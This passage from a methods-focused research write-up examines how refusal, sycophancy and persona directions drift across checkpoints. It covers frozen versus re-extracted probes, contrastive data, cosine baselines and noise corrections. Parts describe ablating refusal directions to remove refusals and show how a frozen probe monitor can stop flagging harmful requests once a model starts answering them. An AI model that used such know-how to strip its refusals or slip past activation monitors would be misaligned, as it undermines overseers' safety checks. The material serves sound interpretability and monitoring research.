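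The experiment does show that the penalty helps, but it is less clear that it helps by reducing rotation. The penalty acts on frozen readings. Suppose it worked perfectly, so that every text kept its old projection onto w_0. The class gap along w_0 would then also keep its old value, ‖v_0‖. Since that gap equals the length of the new vector times its cosine with the old one,

cos θ_t = ‖v_0‖ / ‖v_t‖

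If the new vector were 25% longer than the old one, the penalty could still be zero at a cosine of 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. The penalty therefore preserves the old readings directly and limits rotation only indirectly. The benefit could come from preserving the readings, from limiting rotation, or from keeping the model closer to its starting point in general. An equally strong penalty on random directions would help separate the last explanation from the other two.

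### More rotation, fewer harmful completions

A stronger test of the inference needs training that both rotates the direction and makes the model refuse more. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) provides such a test. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions.

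The study compared four conditions for each task. The first used only the task's 5,000 examples. The other three added 500 replay examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 benign requests with helpful answers. In the exposure condition, the model learned to produce these refusals and answers. In the distillation condition, it learned to match the original model's scores for each possible next token on the same examples. The fourth condition combined exposure and distillation.

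After each task, the researchers re-extracted the refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts. They removed the checkpoint's own direction from its activations and counted how many refusals of 60 other harmful prompts disappeared. The table shows results after the final task, averaged over three task orders. The harmful completions are responses to 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the benign requests come from OR-Bench.

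| Model and training | Cosine with original | Length | Harmful completions | Benign requests refused | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | 3.9% | −29% |
| Mistral, exposure | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
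| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 60.5% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 2.77 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Llama, exposure | 0.827 | 2.51 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 2.79 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 1.4% | 72.3% | 54% |

In both models, exposure rotated the refusal direction furthest and left the fewest harmful completions. Distillation keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones, so it preserves both the refusal direction and the original behaviour, which for Mistral included complying with about half of the harmful requests. Exposure trains the model toward the supplied refusals whatever its original behaviour, and that can require a large change in its activations. Exposure also made Mistral refuse five times as many benign requests, so the model was not better overall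 despite producing fewer harmful completions.

On Mistral, exposure rotated the refusal direction about as much as training on the tasks alone did (44 degrees versus 43), but 1.0% of completions were harmful after exposure, compared with 69.6% after training on the tasks alone. Comparing only distillation with training on the tasks alone would seem to confirm that rotation causes harm, because in both models the condition with less rotation also had fewer harmful completions. Du and colleagues made a similar comparison, in which the penalty kept fairly safe models close to where they began. Exposure breaks the pattern because it moves the model away from its starting point in a different direction.

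The direction's length doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Mistral's direction had nearly the same length and cosine after distillation as after the combined training, but the model gave harmful completions more than six times as often after distillation. A frozen probe would do little better, with a class gap of about 1.5 after training on the tasks alone and 1.8 after exposure.

Fine-tuning can raise or lower safety in publicly released models too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared seven public fine-tunes from the Llama-3.2-1B family with the official instruction-tuned version. Six scored 1 to 14 points worse on its safety tests, and one scored 6 points better. A cosine measures only the size of a rotation, so it could not show whether a fine-tune was safer or less safe than the official version.

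Re-extraction can also produce a direction that has little effect on refusal. After exposure, Llama refused all of the harmful test prompts, but ablating the direction extracted from that checkpoint eliminated only 6% of the refusals, compared with 71% after distillation. The share was already down to 3% after the first task. The new direction still separated the prompts it was extracted from, so that test alone would have missed the problem.

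Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that this does not prove refusal now uses several directions, because a different single direction or another layer might account for it. Measuring refusal as a yes-or-no outcome could also affect the result, since a model that has learned to refuse by a wide margin could lose much of the push toward refusal and still refuse. The negative figure for Mistral deserves little weight, because that model refused only 15% of the prompts to begin with, and the change amounts to about three answers out of 60.

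### When high separability misleads

Separation alone can be misleading, because a refitted probe, like a frozen one, can score highly by picking up a simple difference between prompts. In experiments by Maruyama and Pace, directions for harmful requests had an AUC above 0.9 on held-out prompts even at checkpoints close to random initialization, when the model could not have learned what harm is.

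The early directions probably separated the prompts by their words. An untrained model already gives each token its own vector, so prompts with different words have different activations. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate datasets with different vocabularies, and the held-out prompts shared those vocabularies. When another language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUC rose again as training continued, which is better evidence that the model was learning about harm.

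Rewording removes one shortcut, but sentence structure can also reveal which class a prompt belongs to. Maruyama and Pace therefore used a test set in which the benign prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones and only the harmful content was replaced. On this set, the untrained model's AUC was about 0.5 to 0.7. They also extracted directions from randomly labelled prompts, 20 times per checkpoint. The average AUC was 0.51, as expected, but at later checkpoints single runs scored far above or below that by chance. A single high AUC from a well-trained model is thus weaker evidence than it appears.

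*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that vocabulary had the same influence when the sentences were more closely matched. The main test used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Refitted probes on a small OLMo-2 model were 59% accurate before training, 94% by step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. For these pairs and three other properties, the table shows the step at which probes reached 70% accuracy, alongside the accuracy of a classifier given only which words occurred.

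| Property | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which probes reached 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Correct grammar | 59% | 6,000 |

The easier a property was to detect from words, the earlier the probes found it. The third row used sentences such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother, where neither word alone determines the label. To check that the probe had learned more than a word list, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no key words with them. At the end of pretraining, the probe was 85% accurate and the word classifier 60%. A transfer test like this is much more informative than another test set from the same source.

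Accuracy near its ceiling can also hide later changes. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the noise required fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while accuracy barely moved. Most of this decline came from a change in the scale of the activations, rather than from the representation becoming fragile. After each layer's activations were rescaled to a common size, the noise required was similar at the two steps, 13.8 and then 15.0.

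A fine-tuning comparison held up better. Reblitz-Richardson trained an early checkpoint on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", on folk tales and fables, or on texts by Darwin. The probes' best accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three runs. With activations on a common scale, the noise tolerance was 1.37 after the repeated statements, 1.75 after the stories and 1.87 after Darwin. The 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the stories was 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect is probably real but may be very small.

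If the flattering replies are full of phrases such as "great question", a refitted sycophancy probe could score highly at every checkpoint by detecting words of praise rather than sycophancy. The developer should also test it on replies that endorse a false claim in neutral language, and on warm replies that correct the user.

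## Can the contrastive data change its meaning as the model changes?

Researchers can compare re-extracted directions only if the contrastive data contrast the same thing at every checkpoint. Papers often report using the same data throughout, which can mean three different things.

The researcher may reuse the same texts at every checkpoint, such as the flattering and honest replies that checkpoint 0 wrote. Another option is to reuse only the prompts and let each checkpoint write new replies, as the persona-vector pipeline does. The researcher may also reuse only a labelling rule, such as "the model gave in to a false claim", and sort the prompts into sets by how each checkpoint behaves.

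All three kinds of contrastive data can go wrong as the model changes. Fixed texts may stop resembling anything the model would write. New replies may express the trait differently, or most of them may fail the judge's filter. If prompts are labelled by how the model behaves, some can move from one set to the other.

### A model that stops refusing

Suppose a researcher has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and reads the activation at the last prompt token. The first coordinate stands for how harmful the request is, and the second for whether the model is about to refuse. Checkpoint 0 refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, so the means are

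harmful mean: (3, 4)

harmless mean: (0, 0)

The separating vector v_0 is (3, 4), with length 5. The researcher calls it the harmfulness direction, although refusal contributes more to it than harmfulness does.

Further training then stops the model from refusing but leaves its recognition of harm intact. The harmful mean moves to (3, 0), so v_t is (3, 0) and its cosine with v_0 is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The requests, their labels and the model's representation of harm have not changed. The direction has turned only because the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

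The frozen probe has a problem too, because its class gap falls from 5 to 1.8. With a threshold at 2.5, halfway between the original means, a monitor using this probe would stop flagging the average harmful request just as the model became willing to answer such requests.

Labelling by behaviour causes a different problem. If the model refuses nothing, the refused set is empty and there is no direction to extract. If it still refuses 10 of the 100 harmful requests, the two labelling rules now give different directions, although they gave the same one at checkpoint 0.

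| Labelling rule at checkpoint t | Mean of first set | Mean of second set | v_t | Cosine with v_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: harmful or harmless | (3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (3, 0.4) | 0.70 |
| Behaviour: refused or answered | (3, 4) | (1.42, 0) | (1.58, 4) | 0.96 |

The two new directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.49. The model now answers 90% of the harmful requests it used to refuse, but the behavioural rule still gives almost the same direction as before because the few remaining refusals look just like the old ones.

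The researcher can separate harmfulness from refusal by varying one at a time. Subtracting harmless answered requests from harmful answered ones gives (3, 0), and subtracting harmful answered requests from harmful refused ones gives (0, 4).

### Crossing harmfulness with refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then computed reference directions from a large pool of requests and compared them with directions from small samples. The table gives the average cosines.

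| Reference direction | Harmful refused − harmless answered | Harmless refused − harmless answered | Harmful refused − harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused − harmless answered | 0.92 | 0.10 | not reported |
| Harmful refused − harmful answered | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The first reference direction comes from the usual contrast, in which harmfulness and refusal vary together. It is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates harmless requests the model refused from harmless requests it answered. A researcher who labelled prompts "refused" or "answered" could therefore get very different directions depending on how many of the refused prompts were harmless.

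The two directions with a cosine of 0.28 both contrast refused with answered requests while holding harmfulness fixed, so they would be identical in the two-coordinate example. Sampling noise cannot explain most of the difference between them, because even the noisier contrast, which used harmless requests, had an average cosine of 0.77 between separate samples.

Gemma may represent a justified refusal differently from a mistaken one. But the groups of requests probably differ in other ways too, since the harmless requests a model refuses tend to look dangerous, and the harmful ones it answers are probably less obviously harmful. Researchers can't assign refusals to requests at random, so a crossed design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

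The choice of requests affects the extracted direction even when the labelling rule stays the same. When Joad and colleagues computed the usual contrast on XSTest, the resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.70 with directions from the large pool.

The reason for refusing had a larger effect. The researchers built directions from 11 categories, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. Ten of them used the same pool of harmless requests, so only the requests they were contrasted with changed. Different samples from one category gave directions with an average cosine of at least 0.97, even with 32 requests on each side. Between those ten categories, the cosines ranged from 0.13, for general safety and incomplete requests, to 0.92, for hate speech and crime.

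A change in what a model refuses could therefore look like a change in how it represents refusal. Suppose training makes a model answer more questions about crime but decline more incomplete requests and ask for clarification instead. A direction extracted from the requests the model currently refuses would move away from the direction for crime questions and toward the one for incomplete requests, even if neither of those had changed.

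A steering test that only counts refusals might not reveal the problem. At high strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the wording of the refusals differed. Every classified refusal cited the limits of an AI when the direction came from requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics when it came from inappropriate topics.

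### When each checkpoint writes its own responses

New responses show how the current model expresses a trait, but the same prompts can elicit different versions of that trait as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model classify the texts used to extract their persona vectors by the kind of evil or sycophancy each expressed. In OLMo-3, sadism became more common in the "evil" texts early in pretraining. Indirectness, meaning a failure to confront someone's problematic view, became steadily less common in the sycophantic texts. In Apertus, sadism also became more common, but indirectness did not decline.

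Some of the rotation of persona vectors during pretraining may therefore come from changes in what the model wrote. The study did not run one fixed set of texts through all checkpoints, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The form of the prompt also affects the extracted vector. The three "evil" vectors mentioned earlier, with cosines below 0.5, came from prompts that had the model continue a description of what a character would do, take the character's next turn in a dialogue, or continue a story. Steering with them raised the evil score by similar amounts, averaging 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points over the three types of test, but the kind of evil differed. The description vector produced more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

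The share of generated pairs that passed the filter also varied, from 72% for descriptions to 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. When the researchers replaced the judge with a different language model, the description vectors from the two judges had a cosine of 0.994, the story vectors 0.983 and the dialogue vectors 0.928. The choice of judge thus mattered much less than the form of the prompt. Agreement was lowest where the fewest pairs passed. We would expect this if each pair affects the vector more when fewer pass, but three cases are weak evidence for a trend.

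A low pass rate can also bias the direction. Suppose half the questions for the warmth-trained model ask about facts and half ask for feedback on the user's poems. The first coordinate is sycophancy, with a gap of 4 between the two sides. The second is topic, with +2 for poems and −2 for facts. If both sides cover all the questions, the topic coordinate averages to 0 on each side and the separating vector is (4, 0).

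Suppose the new checkpoint still flatters poets on request but refuses to endorse false facts. The filter removes its refusals, so the sycophantic side contains only replies about poems and its average topic is 2. The honest side still covers both topics, so the separating vector becomes (4, 2), which has turned by 27 degrees. It turned because the subtraction no longer cancels the topics, even though each surviving response is a good example of sycophancy and the judge made no mistakes.

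The researcher can restore (4, 0) by also dropping the honest replies about facts. The vector then describes only flattery about poems, which may be a narrower trait than the original.

### When the texts stay fixed

Saved responses avoid these problems, because the words, the topics and the judge's scores stay the same.

However, the new checkpoint may process these replies as text unlike its own. After warmth training, a blunt correction from checkpoint 0 might contain many words that are now unlikely under the model, while the flattering replies remain close to its usual style. The vector would then partly separate surprising text from familiar text. To check for this, the researcher can compute each set's average log-probability per token at both checkpoints. If the average falls for the honest replies but not for the flattering ones, the two sets have become unequal in a way unrelated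 to the trait.

Joad and colleagues also tested a direction built from prescribed answers, using a template that required the model to reply with either the word "comply" or a stock refusal. In Gemma, removing this direction from the activations eliminated 19% of refusals, compared with 76% for a direction built from ordinary requests. In a small Qwen model, the figures were 45% and 84%. The two sets of requests may have differed in other ways, so prescribed answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with contrasts that don't come from the model's usual behaviour.

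### When the labels depend on behaviour

Behavioural labels connect a direction to what the model does, but two models can behave differently on the same prompt. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured how this affects sycophancy probes. They compared four Qwen and Gemma models, not successive checkpoints of one model. They labelled a prompt sycophantic for a model if that model switched its answer to match the user's stated opinion.

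For each of the 12 ordered pairs of models, the researchers fitted a probe on the first model and transferred it to the second with a realignment map, a transformation they fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. On three tasks whose labels described only the prompt, such as whether a request was harmful, mean-difference probes kept at least 94% of the second model's AUC above chance. On sycophancy, the AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.707, so the probes kept about 74% of the AUC above chance.

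To explain the loss, Alpman and Altun compared four AUCs:

a = the first model's probe on its own activations, with its own labels

b = the same scores, with the second model's labels

c = the carried-over probe on the second model's activations, with the second model's labels

d = the second model's own probe, with its own labels

The total loss is then

d − c = (d − a) + (a − b) + (b − c)

The first term averages to zero because every model comes first in a pair as often as it comes second. The second term is label disagreement, since only the labels change and the scores stay the same. The third is direction loss, which also includes errors in the realignment map. For the mean-difference probe, label disagreement accounts for 0.781 − 0.758 = 0.023 of the loss (31%) and direction loss for 0.758 − 0.707 = 0.051 (69%).

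The split changes when the analysis covers only prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' original answers. These prompts are more revealing because a model that already agrees with the user has no answer to switch. The two models gave the same label to only 70% of these prompts.

| Prompts | Probe | a | b | c | Label disagreement | Direction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% | 69% |
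| All 300 | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% | 36% |
| User opposes both models | Mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% | 2% |
| User opposes both models | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% | 49% |

On the revealing prompts, the mean-difference probe transferred almost perfectly, and nearly all of its apparent loss came from the models giving in on different prompts. But the share of the loss due to this label disagreement varies too much to support a general rule, and the data cover only 32 claims. For the mean-difference probe on all prompts, the 95% interval for label disagreement runs from −0.013 to 0.066, so its sign is uncertain. The split could also change if the researchers changed the activations before the labels.

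The same calculation would be simpler for two checkpoints of one model, because a frozen probe needs no realignment map. The checkpoints' labels would probably agree more often than those of unrelated models, so these percentages should not be applied to checkpoints.

If the warmth-trained model gives in on 40 prompts where checkpoint 0 held firm, those 40 changed labels are part of the value drift the researcher wants to measure. Relabelling the prompts and reporting only a new probe's AUC would hide them.

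Behavioural labels can also become less reliable as a model changes. In the study by Joad and colleagues, three annotators labelled each of 450 XSTest responses as a refusal or not, and all three agreed on 401. The automatic classifier used to label refusals in the main experiments matched the annotators on 96.3% of those 401 responses, but matched the majority label on only 89.5% of all 450. Disputed responses included requests for clarification and partial help after a disclaimer. A model that moved from flat refusals to partial help would therefore produce more responses that are hard to label.

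### Real change, a new scale or a new concept

Researchers who use questionnaires face a similar problem. *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, 1976) distinguishes three kinds of change in people's answers after a programme to improve their organisation. In alpha change, the thing being rated has changed. In beta change, the respondent has recalibrated the scale, and in gamma change, the respondent has redefined the concept.

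Suppose an employee rates a team's openness at 5 out of 7 before a workshop and at 4 afterwards. The team may have become less open. The workshop may instead have introduced the employee to much more open teams, so the same behaviour now gets a 4. Or the employee may have taken openness to mean friendliness before the workshop and willingness to criticise the boss afterwards.

Trait directions have rough counterparts to alpha, beta and gamma change. In case A, neutral activations move between two fixed contrastive means, which resembles alpha change. If the contrastive means shift or spread apart, the same projection marks a different relative position, as it does after beta change. Case E, where the prompts for sycophancy produce refusals, resembles gamma change, and so does the harmfulness direction that loses its refusal component.

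The analogy is weaker in other respects. The employee both observes and rates, so a change in the employee's standards changes the instrument. A frozen probe stays fixed, but its readings can still change if the activations rotate, even when the trait, the scale and the concept stay the same. Re-extraction is closer to the questionnaire because the changed model helps produce the new instrument.

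Checkpoint 0 also still exists, so the researcher can run it on anything that checkpoint t writes. The organisational researchers lacked this advantage, because an employee who has attended the workshop can no longer rate the team as they would have before it.

### Checks on the data

That advantage lets us compare fixed and regenerated responses directly. Here v(i, j) is the separating vector computed from checkpoint i's activations on the texts that checkpoint j wrote. The table compares case E, in which only the responses change, with a 90-degree rotation of all activations, which leaves the meaning of the texts unchanged.

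| Activations from | Texts from | Case E: new responses are refusals | 90-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 0 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Checkpoint t | Checkpoint 0 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint t | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Checkpoint t | Checkpoint t | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

With regenerated responses alone, the researcher would see only the first and last rows, which are the same in both cases, and would miss the middle rows that distinguish them. Real changes will often be a mixture of the two. The comparison also works only if the activations come from the response. If they come from the prompt, there are no responses to exchange, and a crossed design like that of Joad and colleagues is more useful.

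Researchers should report pass rates with every regenerated direction, separately for each side of the contrast and for each question. An overall rate of 50% could mean that half of the responses to each question passed, which leaves the mix of topics unchanged, or that all responses to half of the questions passed and none of the others did, which changes it. Reading some of the responses that passed and some that failed would also show whether the model now expresses the trait differently.

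Using several independent contrasts makes it less likely that one quirk of the data will determine the result. For sycophancy, the contrasts might cover false facts, political opinions and feedback on creative work, each in more than one wording. In their study of subliminal learning, Liu and colleagues also scored the training texts with prompts that expressed the same preference in different words, but they still list poorly specified probes as an open problem.

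Pooling the contrasts into one direction can capture more of what they share than a single contrast does. Joad and colleagues found that, in Gemma, removing a direction built from all 11 categories eliminated an average of 46% of refusals over five random draws of requests, while no single category's direction eliminated more than 14%. But if warmth training makes the model agree with users' opinions without changing how it handles facts, a pooled direction would hide that difference, so the researcher should report the separate contrasts as well.

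## What does the cosine between two re-extracted directions mean?

Suppose the sycophancy directions extracted before and after the warmth training have a cosine of 0.8. Training may have rotated the direction by 37 degrees. But the cosine can also be 0.8 when the direction hasn't moved, if the researcher extracts it from too few examples, and rescaling the activations can change the cosine a lot. To interpret the cosine, the researcher needs to know what it would have been if the model had not changed.

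### What a cosine leaves out

The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the two directions or on a common shift, which the subtraction removes. It also doesn't account for how much the activations vary along each direction, although this determines whether two directions give similar scores.

Suppose a model's activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 5, 1 and 1 across a set of texts. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.36, or an angle of 69 degrees. Yet the scores they give the texts have a correlation of 0.93, because both depend mostly on the first coordinate, which varies most. If that coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the correlation would be 0.12, and the cosine would still be 0.36.

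Alpman and Altun carried probes from one model to another. For a probe that separated hard maths problems from easy ones, the carried-over direction had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the second model's own direction, but it kept about 95% of the AUC above chance. The 95% is imprecise because the test had just 108 problems, but the probe was clearly still useful despite the low cosine.

### What chance would produce

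The squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/d. Two random directions therefore typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. This gives the earlier figure of 0.016 for 4,096 coordinates, and 0.031 for 1,024.

This assumes that every orientation is equally likely, but in real activations a few outlier dimensions dominate the variance (*Concepts Whisper*, 2026). Suppose ten of the 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated directions that vary in the same way as these activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, nearly ten times the figure for uniformly random directions. A better baseline comes from unrelated contrasts, such as long against short prompts, extracted from the same model with the same procedure.

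Exceeding chance is also a low standard for a cosine. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction for shared human preferences with directions for eleven named concepts, using 10,000 random directions to estimate the alignment expected by chance. A concept's direction depended on which model had written its contrastive texts, and this effect was larger than the alignments being measured.

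### How sampling noise lowers the cosine

At the other end of the scale, the split-half cosine estimates how high the cosine would be for an unchanged direction. The researcher randomly divides the contrastive data into two halves, extracts a direction from each at the same checkpoint, and computes the cosine between them. Both halves estimate the same direction, so any shortfall from 1 comes from sampling noise. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses this value, rather than 1, as the reference for comparing two directions.

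Varshney gives a formula for the split-half cosine of a difference-of-means direction. It needs three quantities:

n = the number of examples in each class

d = the number of coordinates in an activation

ρ = δ/σ, the distance δ between the true class means, divided by the typical standard deviation σ of one coordinate within a class

The mean of n examples has a random error with variance σ²/n in each coordinate. Subtracting one class mean from the other doubles the variance to 2σ²/n, and using only half the examples doubles it again to 4σ²/n. Over d coordinates, the error adds 4dσ²/n to the direction's expected squared length, which becomes δ² + 4dσ²/n. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product, which stays at δ². Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

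expected split-half cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Varshney tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 coordinates, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. At the layer with the largest separation, ρ was 61.33, so

κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627

and the expected cosine is 1 / (1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994. The measured value was also 0.994, and the formula was accurate to within 0.001 at all six layers tested. Even with such well-separated classes, sampling noise alone puts the two half-sample directions about 6 degrees apart.

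Directions from two independent full-size samples have a slightly higher cosine than split-half directions, because each has half the error variance. Replacing 4σ²/n with 2σ²/n gives a cosine of 1 / (1 + 2/κ), or 0.997 in this example. A researcher who has measured a split-half cosine S can estimate the full-size cosine as 2S / (1 + S).

The table shows how quickly agreement falls when the classes are closer together.

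| Examples per class (n) | Coordinates (d) | ρ | κ | Split-half cosine | Two independent full-size samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,536 | 61.33 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 112.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 3 | 1.125 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The low cosine in the last row may be surprising, because a ρ of 3 is not a weak contrast. If the classes were round clouds, the true direction would separate them with an AUC of 0.98. But small errors in 4,096 coordinates add up, and a direction extracted from 512 examples per class has a cosine of only 0.6 with the true one. Two such directions with independent errors have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other.

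To use the formula, the researcher has to estimate ρ without counting noise as separation. Errors lengthen the extracted direction, so the researcher has to subtract 2dσ²/n from its squared length. In Varshney's simulations with 2,048 coordinates and 256 examples per class, the uncorrected estimate was 5.0 for a true ρ of 3.0 and 4.0 for a true ρ of 0.5, so a very weak contrast can look almost as strong as a moderate one.

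*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how agreement between steering vectors grows with sample size on 36 datasets. Most vectors built from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector built from 500. If the 100 pairs came from those same 500, the two vectors shared some of their errors, and a cosine of 0.9 between them corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100. Agreement with a larger sample that contains the smaller one therefore overstates how stable the direction is.

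### The same prompts at both checkpoints

Researchers usually run the same prompts through both checkpoints. If the flattering replies in the sample happen to be unusually long, both directions will partly reflect length. This shared error raises the cosine.

The last row of the table shows how large the effect can be. There, the error in a full-size direction has 1.78 times the squared length of the true difference. Suppose the errors at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8. If the true direction has not moved, the expected cosine is

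(1 + 0.8 × 1.78) / (1 + 1.78) = 0.87

compared with 0.36 for independent samples. If training has rotated the true direction by 90 degrees but left the errors as correlated as before, the expected cosine is

(0 + 0.8 × 1.78) / (1 + 1.78) = 0.51

When both directions are extracted from the same prompts, a complete rotation can produce a cosine that looks like partial preservation. To avoid this, the researcher can extract the old direction from one half of the prompts and the new direction from the other half, then swap the halves and average the two cosines. The right baseline for that average is the split-half cosine within each checkpoint.

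Varshney's study of quantisation shows why each checkpoint needs its own noise estimate. Varshney extracted a refusal direction from 89 prompts per class, then extracted it again from copies of the model stored with 8 and 4 bits per weight. The cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 for the 8-bit copy and 0.9647 for the 4-bit copy.

Inside the 4-bit model, the split-half cosine averaged 0.9803 over 200 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The observed cosine of 0.9647 is more than two standard deviations lower, so Varshney concluded that 4-bit storage had rotated the direction. The original model's split-half cosine of 0.9825 would not have been enough to support this conclusion, because quantisation adds errors that vary from prompt to prompt and could have made the 4-bit model noisier. If the 4-bit model's own split-half cosine had been 0.965, that noise could have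 explained the result.

The test is biased against finding a rotation, because shared prompts raise the cosine between models but not the agreement between the two halves. It also can't detect a small rotation. With this sample, it would miss a shortfall of less than about 0.01, so Varshney describes the 8-bit result as no detected movement, not as proof that the direction stayed the same.

Even a very high cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the sample size. Varshney discusses a published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B and a compressed copy. The original study did not report how many prompts it used. Varshney estimates that the split-half cosine would be 0.958 or 0.984 with 100 prompts per class, depending on how separation scales with model width, and 0.996 or 0.998 with 1,024. The published value is above both estimates for 100 prompts, but with 1,024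 it could be slightly too low for an unchanged direction.

### Correcting for unreliability

If noise lowers the cosine by a known amount, the researcher can try to undo it. With independent errors, the observed cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by how well each extracted direction matches its own true direction. This gives a correction that Charles Spearman introduced for correlations in 1904:

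corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(R_0 × R_t)

R_0 and R_t are the reliabilities, meaning the cosines between directions extracted from independent samples within each checkpoint. The observed cosine and both reliabilities must come from samples of the same size. If both reliabilities are 0.6, an observed cosine of 0.54 becomes 0.9 after correction, so most of the apparent rotation was noise. If both are 0.97, it becomes 0.56, and most of the rotation remains.

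Alpman and Altun used this correction to compare probe directions across models. Their mean-difference directions had reliabilities of 0.78 to 0.97 on four tasks. After they corrected for noise and for the limits of their realignment map, agreement between directions from different models was still only 0.21 to 0.63, so sampling noise could not explain most of the disagreement.

The correction breaks down when the reliabilities are low. If both are really 0.1 but the researcher's estimates happen to be 0.04, an observed cosine of 0.06 is corrected to 1.5, which is impossible. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, report this problem in real data. They compared two scores for how hard an image is to classify, each averaged over two training runs, in 100 image classes. The corrected correlation was outside the range of −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

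Using separate data for the observed correlation and the reliabilities does not solve this. Li and Ni proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average squared error of the correction is still infinite. An estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by it can produce an arbitrarily large number.

Li and Ni propose instead to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of each one's plausible range. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs with 50 items. With 500 items it usually applied the correction, and the average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.048. Li and Ni studied correlations, but dividing by a reliability near zero causes the same problem for cosines. A researcher with a split-half cosine of 0.1 therefore needs to collect more contrastive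 data instead of applying a correction.

Errors shared by the two extractions raise the cosine, so the correction can give a value that is too high. In the example with an unchanged direction and the same prompts at both checkpoints, the correction would turn 0.87 into 0.87 / 0.36 = 2.4, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The researcher has to use different halves of the data at the two checkpoints before correcting.

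### Coordinates and inner products

The cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. In the three-coordinate example, dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation turns the directions into (0.12, 0.8, 0) and (0.12, 0, 0.8), and their cosine falls from 0.36 to 0.02. The raw directions looked alike because of their large first coordinate, which contributes little to the cosine after rescaling.

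Neither the raw nor the rescaled cosine is correct in general. A raw cosine may mostly reflect a few very large coordinates, which is why Tsatsos rescaled the activations before computing angles. A rescaled cosine gives small, noisy coordinates as much weight as large ones. The researcher should report both, and should rescale both checkpoints by checkpoint 0's standard deviations. Rescaling each checkpoint by its own would make a change in the spread of one coordinate look like a rotation of the direction.

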